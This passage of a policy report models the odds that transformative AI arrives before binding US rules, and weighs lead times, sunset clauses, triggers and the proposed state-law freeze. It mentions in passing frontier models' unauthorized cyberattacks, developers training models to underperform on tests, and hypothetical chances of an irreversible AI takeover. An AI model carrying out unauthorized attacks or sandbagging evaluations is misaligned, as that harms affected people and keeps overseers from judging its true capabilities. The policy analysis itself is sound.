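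With A = 6 and R = 3, AI comes first with probability 3/9, or 1/3, and the median window is 18/9, or two years. If A is 2 and R is still 3, the probability rises to 60% and the median window shrinks to 1.2 years. The table gives both results for several other values of A and R.

| Median wait for AI | Rules in 2 years | Rules in 3 years | Rules in 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 50%, 1.0 years | 60%, 1.2 years | 75%, 1.5 years |
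| 6 years | 25%, 1.5 years | 33%, 2.0 years | 50%, 3.0 years |
| 15 years | 12%, 1.8 years | 17%, 2.5 years | 29%, 4.3 years |

### Why the window is shorter than either wait

If both dates in the first example were certain, rules would arrive after three years and AI after six, so the window would last three years. Uncertainty shortens the window because an early arrival of either one closes it. After two years there is a 79% chance that AI has not arrived and a 63% chance that rules have not. The chance that neither has arrived is 0.79 × 0.63, or 50%.

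People tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will happen. Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, attribute this to anchoring, in which people start from the chance of a single event and don't adjust far enough. They describe an experiment in which people could bet on drawing a red marble from a bag that was half red, or on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries, with replacement, from a bag that was 10% red. Most preferred the single draw, although the seven tries had a slightly better chance of winning, 52% compared with 50%.

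Sigman also proves that the length of the wait for the first event doesn't depend on which event it is. In the example, AI's median wait is six years. But in the third of futures where AI arrives before the rules, its median wait is only two years, because if AI took longer, the rules would usually come first. An official who prepares for AI in six years is therefore planning for too late a date in the futures where AI arrives without rules.

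### The developer's odds

The formula is simpler for a developer who knows its project will take n years. The project finishes before the rules arrive with probability 2^(−n/R). The last column of the table gives the probability that it also finishes before any competitor, assuming a six-year median wait for the competitors.

| Project takes | Finishes before rules (R = 3) | Finishes before rules and competitors |
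|---|---|---|
| 2 years, as planned | 63% | 50% |
| 3 years, a 50% overrun | 50% | 35% |
| 4 years, a 100% overrun | 40% | 25% |

Each extra year of development reduces the developer's remaining chance of finishing before the rules by about a fifth. A founder who plans for two years will quote a 63% chance, but should average over the possible overruns. The earlier example of a two-year plan allowed a 10% chance of finishing six months early and a 20% chance of taking more than four years or never finishing. Those probabilities give about a 42% chance of finishing before the rules, if the last 20% is counted as failure.

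Missing the deadline wouldn't necessarily end a project, because some rules would cause little delay. But a budget that leaves no room for compliance has a less than even chance of being realistic, even though the founder's own schedule suggested a chance of nearly two in three.

### When the dates move together

The formulas assume that the two dates are independent, but some events would affect both. If an AI system does something alarming, people learn that AI is further along than they thought, and legislators come under pressure to act.

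In 2026, frontier models' unauthorized cyberattacks and rapid progress led advocates, experts and some industry leaders to urge Congress to intervene, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). In mid-September, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

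A forecaster can account for causes that affect both A and R by using two or more scenarios, each with its own A and R. For example, a fast scenario, in which both medians are two years, might be as likely as a slow one, in which the median is 15 years for AI and six for rules.

| | AI comes first | Median window |
|---|---|---|
| Fast world (A = 2, R = 2) | 50% | 1.0 years |
| Slow world (A = 15, R = 6) | 29% | 4.3 years |
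| Equal mix of the two | 39% | 1.9 years |
| Medians averaged first (A = 8.5, R = 4) | 32% | 2.7 years |

The probability for the mix is the average of 50% and 29%. Averaging the medians first gives a lower probability and a window about ten months too long, because it assumes a moderate scenario that nobody expects and leaves out the chance that AI arrives very soon.

Most of the difference comes from the averaging rather than the link between the dates. If each wait for AI were equally likely to be paired with either wait for rules, AI would come first 41% of the time and the median window would be 1.7 years. The link slightly lowers the probability and lengthens the window, because rules come sooner in the world where AI comes sooner.

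That helps only if alarm speeds up lawmaking. An older essay, the Foundation for American Innovation's *Will there be major AI legislation before 2025*, was optimistic about this. It pointed out that Congress took the pandemic seriously in March 2020, well before deaths peaked, and expected Congress to take AGI seriously before it was "literally at our doorstep". But Congress can take a threat seriously long before a law takes effect. If rules still took six years in the fast world, AI would come first 75% of the time there and 52% of the time in the mix.

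Other shared causes have different effects. A financial crash could delay AI by cutting off investment, and delay rules by giving Congress more urgent work. A boom could bring AI sooner and fund lobbying that delays rules, and both effects would make it less likely that rules come first.

In the mixture, the expected remaining wait also grows as time passes without AI or rules, whereas with a single constant chance it never changes. Two years without either would raise the probability of the slow world from 50% to 74%, and the median remaining window would then be 2.9 years, a year longer than at the start.

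### Four errors to check for

Transformative AI needs a separate forecast from the Automated Coder, a milestone for coding AI. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses a scenario in which getting from the Automated Coder to an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field takes 18 months at full speed. Suppose the median wait for the Automated Coder is two years and R is 3. The Automated Coder then has a 60% chance of arriving before binding rules. If it does, there is a 71% chance that no binding rules arrive in the following 18 months. The more capable AI therefore has only a 42% chance of arriving before the rules.

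The same mistake can happen on the legal side, when someone uses the date a bill passes instead of the date its duties begin. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) points out that most duties in the SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan House discussion draft, would begin 18 months after it passes.

A forecast that assumes no slowdown has to be adjusted for possible government action before it can be used to predict what will happen. In AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario that recommends a course of action, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Rodriguez and Cox, AI Futures Project gives something like this plan a 5–20% chance of happening, so the 2030 date needs that adjustment.

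The calculation of which comes first, however, needs an AI date that assumes no slowdown from regulation, because R already accounts for regulation. Suppose A = 6 and R = 3, and that rules, once in force, double the remaining median wait for AI from six years to twelve. The overall median wait for AI, including the possible slowdown, is then 8.5 years. Entering 8.5 as A would give a 26% chance that AI comes first, when the right answer is 33%.

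**Counting a weak law as the end of the window lowers the estimated chance that AI comes first.** California has required large developers to publish safety plans since January 2026, so by the weakest standard the window has already closed there. Suppose a forecaster expects powerful AI in six years (A = 6), a federal reporting duty in three (R = 3), and a power to limit training in six (R = 6). The chance that AI arrives first is then 33% if the reporting duty counts as the end of the window, and 50% if only the power to limit training does.

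A forecast that "a frontier AI bill" will pass by a certain date could refer to any of the bills now before Congress, which differ widely in how much they would restrict companies. Hashim and colleagues describe the revised FRONTIER Act as having no binding federal safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would go further by letting CAISI, a federal testing center, limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities.

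Some measures aren't laws. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary, and Gan notes that it sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race between companies, but a common limit on the share of computing power they spend on making models more capable would stretch the 18 months to 69. The model's inputs are illustrative too, and it takes the 18 months from the AI Futures Project.

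The administration's informal control over releases is harder to classify, because companies have treated it as compulsory. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, explains that the government hadn't published the framework by mid-October, so even which models it covers was unclear. A forecaster can't count it as a rule on development without knowing whether it applies before release and what happens to companies that ignore it.

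**Assuming a constant yearly chance can mislead when the chance is rising.** With A = 6, a constant chance implies an 11% probability that transformative AI arrives in the first year. If companies still have several problems to solve, the yearly chance may be much lower at first and much higher later. The chance of binding rules also changes over time. A bill with an 18-month delay can't impose its main duties next month, although the SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately.

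Elections also change the odds. Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which a majority said AI and data centers had strongly influenced their vote. Yet by November some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI, to protect their committees' authority.

### Letting the chances change

A simulation avoids the constant-chance assumption by generating thousands of possible futures. A spreadsheet is enough:

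1. Choose a world, if there is more than one, according to its probability.
2. Go through the future month by month. Draw a random number between 0 and 1 for AI and another for rules. An event happens if its number is below that month's chance.
3. Stop when either event happens, and record which it was and when. (If both happen in the same month, toss a coin.)
4. Repeat 10,000 times and count the results, which will usually be within one percentage point of the exact probability.

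The monthly chances can follow any pattern. They can rise as AI speeds up research, jump when a new Congress meets, or stay at zero until a law's duties could take effect. An alarming event in one month can raise both chances in later months, so the calculation can account for the link between the two dates.

The next table shows the results such a simulation would give for A = 6 and R = 3 if the chances changed over time but both medians stayed the same. In the rows with a rising chance, the probability that AI arrives in a given year, if it hasn't already, rises from 2% in the first year to 19% in the sixth. In the rows with a delay, no rules can apply for the first 18 months, after which their chance is constant and twice what it would be without the delay.

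| Assumption | AI comes first | Median window |
|---|---|---|
| Both chances constant | 33% | 2.0 years |
| Rules delayed | 33% | 2.4 years |
| AI's chance rises | 29% | 2.5 years |
| Rules delayed and AI's chance rises | 24% | 2.7 years |

The simple formula therefore makes the window about eight months too short in this example and AI's chance of coming first somewhat too high. The delay matters more to a developer. With the delay included, a two-year project finishes before the rules 79% of the time instead of 63%, but if it takes four years, its chance drops to 31% instead of 40%. The two-year overrun lowers the developer's chance by 48 percentage points, compared with 23 under the simple formula.

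Assuming that the yearly chance of powerful AI arriving will never rise causes a much larger error. If AI has a 2% chance of arriving in the coming year and a forecaster applies that rate to every later year, the median wait becomes about 34 years instead of six. AI then appears to have only an 8% chance of arriving before the rules, compared with 29% under the rising curve.

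## Choosing policies when the date is uncertain

The choice of which policies to start depends on the chance that AI will arrive before binding rules, but also on each policy's drawbacks if AI comes late, how much it helps if AI comes early, and how long it takes to put in place. A government that puts the chance at 33% could license every large training run, hire people to test new models, or wait a year for better evidence.

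### Which mistake costs more

Advocates of early action often argue that preparing too soon does much less harm than preparing too late. Sarma and colleagues present this argument and the case against it in an April 2026 report for RAND. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, companies could deploy dangerous systems without safeguards while officials improvise rules. If it arrives in 2050, a government that prepared in the 2020s will only have paid early for technical staff, testing and monitoring, which are useful anyway.

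The argument is weaker for rules that restrict companies. Large developers can afford lawyers and auditors more easily than start-ups can, so compliance costs may protect incumbents. Lost innovation is easy to overlook because nobody can count the research that never began. Holding back a finished model is also expensive. Willison (2026) quotes the policy analyst Dean Ball, who argues that a frontier model earns high margins only until competitors catch up, so every week of delay leaves the company less time to recover its costs.

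Early rules may also fit the wrong technology. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) gives the example of the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which the personal computer made mostly obsolete almost as soon as Congress passed it. The paper adds that once a government commits to one kind of regulation, changing course is slow and costly.

Sarma and colleagues respond by separating policies that are worthwhile on any timeline from those that make sense only on some. The first group includes building expertise and the ability to evaluate AI systems, tracking trends, and creating forums for international talks. The second includes strict near-term safety requirements, which make sense if transformative AI is close, and waiting to see what happens to jobs, which makes sense if it is far off.

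The timing of a policy should also depend on its subject. Security measures should respond to what AI systems can demonstrably do and assume the earlier plausible dates. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts. Help for displaced workers can wait until jobs disappear, but the government needs years to build the retraining and insurance programs that would provide it.

The division is sensible, but none of the policies on RAND's list for any timeline restricts a developer. A government that adopted all of them would understand a dangerous system well but might still have no power to stop it.

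### When it pays to wait

A government that waits a year will know more about AI and may avoid a rule it would regret. But a company could finish a dangerous system during that year, and some harm is irreversible.

Suppose AI has a 20% chance of turning out to be dangerous, and a rule that costs $10 billion would prevent $100 billion of damage if it does. Imposing the rule now costs $10 billion, and never imposing it costs $20 billion on average. If the government can learn in a year whether AI is dangerous and impose the rule only if it is, the average cost falls to $2 billion.

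That assumes the damage can't happen first. Let q be the chance that, if AI is dangerous, the damage occurs before the year is over. The average cost of waiting, in billions of dollars, is then

0.2 × (100q + 10(1 − q)) = 2 + 18q

Waiting is cheaper than acting now if q is below 44%. But if tests would miss a dangerous system half the time, waiting costs $11 billion even when q is zero, and acting now is better. Someone who recommends waiting should therefore be able to say what the government will learn and how reliable that information will be.

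The economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman built a fuller model in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In it, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or adopt a new one that improves faster. The new technology might be capable of causing a disaster, and people become more confident that it is safe each year that passes without one. If a disaster happens, it does more damage the more productive the technology has become, and some sectors that adopted it can't switch back to the old one.

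In this model, society should adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the damage from a disaster rises in proportion to the technology's gains, society should adopt a technology more slowly when it could bring faster growth, because a disaster would destroy more. Companies adopt too early when they bear only part of the damage. A single rule for all sectors helps but usually isn't enough, so regulators may need to keep the technology out of the riskiest sectors for longer.

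The model is about adoption, but a frontier system could do harm while its developer is still testing it. The main version of the model also assumes that people learn about the danger simply by waiting. If they learn mostly by using AI, slower adoption also slows their learning.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, shows in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024) that going faster could be worth a very large risk, depending heavily on how much people value becoming very rich. In one example, AI raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year. If every doubling of income adds equally to people's well-being, society should keep using AI for 40 years. Incomes would then be 55 times as high, and the total chance of extinction would be about one in three. If the value of extra income declines somewhat faster, society should stop after four and a half years, with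 a total risk of 4%. Jones also finds that society should accept more risk if AI would lengthen lives.

### What different camps would do now

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to spread slowly because companies have to turn new methods into products and customers have to reorganize work around them. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which had enormous effects over decades. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society resilient to harm from any source than limit who may build powerful AI, arguing that such limits concentrate the technology in a few companies and create single points of failure. They want governments to fund research on how people use AI, collect reports of accidents, protect whistleblowers and strengthen defenses against attacks such as hacking.

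Their account fits AI's small effect on the economy so far, but it fits AI research less well. An AI company can use a new model for its own research as soon as training ends, without having to persuade customers to adopt it. Anthropic estimates that Claude already led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026. Someone who doubts the forecast can still accept most of the pair's recommendations, because accident reports and better defenses are useful on any timeline.

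Winter and Bullock think that transformative AI could arrive within ten years and that nobody knows enough about it to write detailed rules. They would avoid heavy regulation for now and spend almost without limit on the government's capacity to regulate later, including experts, secure testing, access to information and flexible legal powers. They would accept a 95% chance of wasting the money on a given measure because the stakes are high. They want to start now because hiring and testing programs take years to build.

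In *The Most Dangerous Time in AI Policy*, Leicht makes a related case for waiting until human-level AI is in wide use before writing specific rules on superintelligence. Until then, Leicht would prepare for job losses, widen access to AI across countries and help officials keep up with the technology. This policy also depends on a timeline, because Leicht assumes that years will pass between human-level AI and superintelligence. If the gap is six months, there will be little time to write the rules.

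The AI Futures Project wants to limit development directly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* responds to an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier companies asked the US government to help develop the tools to slow automated AI development. It offers four options, roughly from the simplest to the most demanding:

1. Pause improvements to frontier models, including unreleased ones. Companies could spend all their computing power on serving customers.
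2. Require companies to spend, for example, at least 70% of their computing power on outside customers and 25% on safety research, and to publish the code and results of that research. A company would gain little by disguising other work as safety research, because its competitors could copy it.
3. Let companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier.
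4. Cap the risk each company may create, as judged by independent assessors with an employee's level of access.

The project illustrates the fourth option with hypothetical numbers because it is highly uncertain about the real ones. In its example, assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if development goes at full speed, and at about 40% if the cap slows American companies as much as possible while keeping them ahead of China. Limiting each company to about a 1% risk of causing a takeover per month would keep the total risk from three companies within that 40% for about 17 months. The project calls such a limit enormously high, but thinks companies might still find it extremely difficult to meet.

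All the forecasters in the group agree that aggressive limits should begin by the time the Automated Coder arrives, but they disagree about whether to begin today. For now, they want the government to pilot a requirement that 5% to 20% of computing power go to safety research, and arrange for auditors to work inside the companies. The project estimates that China would catch up in about a year if American companies stopped, so limits in the United States alone could gain only about that much time.

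*AI 2040: Plan A* is the project's proposal for gaining more time. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, explains how it would work. The United States and China would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace existing ones, and move them into data centers that each side could inspect. Companies would keep developing AI under a limit on its capabilities, which the two governments would raise together. From the mid-2030s, the governments would hold the limit at the level of the best human experts and use AI systems at that level to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

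The plan also has a deadline. The project thinks a secret program using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors might miss would need more than a decade to become decisive, but cheaper hardware would eventually make cheating easier, and treaties often collapse. The verification equipment is one or two years from being ready, so governments would have to start developing it well before they reached an agreement. According to Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice*, the deal also relies on making AI research public.

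A commenter on the AI Futures Project announcement objected that the scenario doesn't explore the possibility that a government might take over the AI companies if it believed superintelligence was near. This doesn't weaken the case for developing the equipment, since any agreement with China would need it, whoever owned the companies.

### Counting back from the lead time

A policy's lead time is how long it takes to start working after a government decides to pursue it. The government should start before the chance that transformative AI arrives within that lead time exceeds the highest risk it will tolerate.

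Take a licensing agency that needs three years: one to pass the law, one to write the rules and one to hire and train staff. The forecaster from the start of this report gives AI a 10% chance of arriving within two years of the end of 2026, 50% within eight and 90% within 32. The curve through those points gives these risks:

| Start | Agency ready | Chance that AI arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | End of 2029 | 18% |
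| End of 2027 | End of 2030 | 26% |
| End of 2028 | End of 2031 | 33% |
| End of 2031 | End of 2034 | 50% |

A government that tolerates a 25% risk of being too late has to start by November 2027. One that tolerates only 10% should have started at the end of 2025, so it needs to start now and look for a faster policy to cover the gap. An official who subtracts three years from the median date of 2034 would start at the end of 2031 and accept a 50% risk.

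The tolerance should depend on the policy's cost. Waiting from the end of 2026 to the end of 2027 adds about eight percentage points to the risk. If the agency only tests models, waiting saves its annual cost of $100 million, so starting now is worthwhile if the agency would prevent at least $1.3 billion of harm. If licensing would also cost the industry $10 billion a year, the threshold is over a hundred times higher. Consistent with RAND's distinction, a small probability justifies an early start on cheap preparation, but an expensive restriction needs a larger one.

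Governments can do much of the preparation before they decide to restrict anyone. If the law, rules and staff are already in place, officials might be able to start licensing within six months. Under the same forecast, the chance that transformative AI arrives in the next six months is only about 0.5%.

### Triggers, sunset clauses and standby powers

Three legal tools let a government prepare now and decide later. A trigger is an event agreed in advance that starts a policy or a review. A sunset clause ends a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it. A standby power is one officials already hold but may use only under stated conditions.

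Sarma and colleagues suggest reviewing long-timeline assumptions when AI can complete software projects of several weeks by itself, or when it substantially automates more than half of AI research. Both would be useful for a review, but the first comes far too late to start work on a policy that takes three years to prepare. At the recent pace, AI's 80% time horizon doubles every 129 days, which is about 8.5 doublings in three years. For such a policy to be ready when the horizon reached one working month, work on it would need to start when the horizon was about 28 minutes, close to GPT-5's level in August 2025.

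People may also disagree about whether the event has happened. Anthropic's 26% comes from ratings by its own models, and another company could define "substantially automates" differently. A developer could train a model to underperform on the test that matters, although the AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably detect this. The Institute for Security and Technology points to a 2022 federal law whose key term officials still hadn't settled four years later.

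Another reason Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic trip wires is that AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and no single one changed policy much. The AI Futures Project also worries about waiting for the Automated Coder, because companies may have built something more dangerous by the time everyone agrees that it exists.

What happens when officials do nothing is just as important. The Institute for Security and Technology found that OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules would let a company release its model if the evaluator missed a deadline. A rule that kept the model on hold until the evaluation was finished would put the pressure on the government instead, but it would also delay safe models when the agency is short of staff.

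Sunset clauses can remove a law that people still need. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies exchange information about threats without antitrust liability. Political objections to the agency behind it have helped hold up a long-term renewal, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Sunset clauses can also fail in the opposite way, when governments renew measures out of habit. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and presidents have extended it every year since.

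A law's expiry date also has to fit the forecast. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from an advocacy group, would let its federal rules lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed them. In the example above, transformative AI has a 54% chance of arriving within nine years but only an 18% chance within three, so a three-year law meant to address it would probably expire before it arrived.

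Standby powers fail when officials are unwilling or unable to use them, as when President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the TikTok law. Regular exercises would at least show whether the staff could carry out an order. Officials could also abuse standby powers to punish a company the government dislikes. The AI Futures Project notes that a fixed limit on computing power is harder to abuse this way than a judgment about risk.

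A plan by researchers at the Institute for Progress, described in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, combines these devices. The government would first set thresholds at which automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources toward making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. The researchers aren't sure that slowing development would do more good than harm, but they say their strategy will be impossible without preparation now. Their uncertainty is a good reason to prefer a standby plan to an immediate limit.

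### The three-year freeze as a bet

Supporters of the proposed three-year freeze on state laws about AI development are betting that states won't need new rules of their own before it ends, either because AI will develop slowly enough or because federal rules will be sufficient.

The freeze could affect states for longer than three years, because the median rule in the earlier comparison took 23 months to go from proposal to first duties. Unless states passed laws in advance that took effect the day the freeze ended, new laws might not apply until about five years after it began. The table shows the chance that transformative AI arrives in each period, assuming the yearly chance is constant.

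| Median wait for AI | Within three years | Within five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 65% | 82% |
| 6 years | 29% | 44% |
| 15 years | 13% | 21% |

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, made the same point at a December panel that Keith covered, saying that three years is "a lifetime in AI". If AI's time horizon doubled every 129 days, it would grow about 360-fold during the three-year freeze.

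Supporters of the freeze argue that one national standard would be cheaper to follow than many state ones, particularly for small companies. The trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the total depends on the group's assumptions. Most of the benefit would come from overriding laws about how businesses use AI, which the June draft would have left to the states.

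Recent history is evidence against the bet. If the Senate hadn't rejected the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, frontier developers would probably have no state or federal safety duties today.

A freeze that came with strong federal rules would be better, but the timing in the June draft was flawed. Roll Call reports that CAISI, the federal center that would receive audits and incident reports, would lose its powers three years after enactment, just as the freeze expired. Unless Congress renewed those powers, the federal government would lose much of its authority when the states regained theirs.

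Congress could still take this bet. According to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), Representative Obernolte said in late November that House Republicans hoped to pass the summer's AI bill before the new Congress meets on January 3. Representative Trahan's revision would avoid the bet by letting stricter state laws stand. A compromise could end the freeze early if federal duties weren't in force within a year or if AI passed an agreed threshold.

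### When a forecast date passes

Policies that depend on a particular date lose support if that date passes without transformative AI. Suppose one group of forecasters gave it a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2029, another gave it 10%, and an official gave the two groups equal weight. If it hasn't arrived by then, the official should lower the first group's weight only from 50% to 36%. The public is likely to judge that group more harshly, especially if it presented its median as a prediction.

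A successful policy can also make a sound forecast look wrong. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing. If they adopted the plan and superintelligence did not arrive that year, critics could cite this as proof that the plan was unnecessary. Forecasters can reduce this problem by stating which policies their date assumes and what they expect to see before then. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2030 should be able to name results in 2028 that would change their mind.

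Officials should also avoid justifying an agency with a single predicted arrival year. On the forecast in the lead-time example, the chance that AI arrives within three years is 18% at the end of 2026. If AI still hasn't arrived at the end of 2029, and nothing else has changed the forecast, the chance that it arrives in the next three years is 26%. A legislature that closed the agency then, because it took the missed date for a false alarm, would be closing it when AI was more likely to arrive within three years than when the agency opened.
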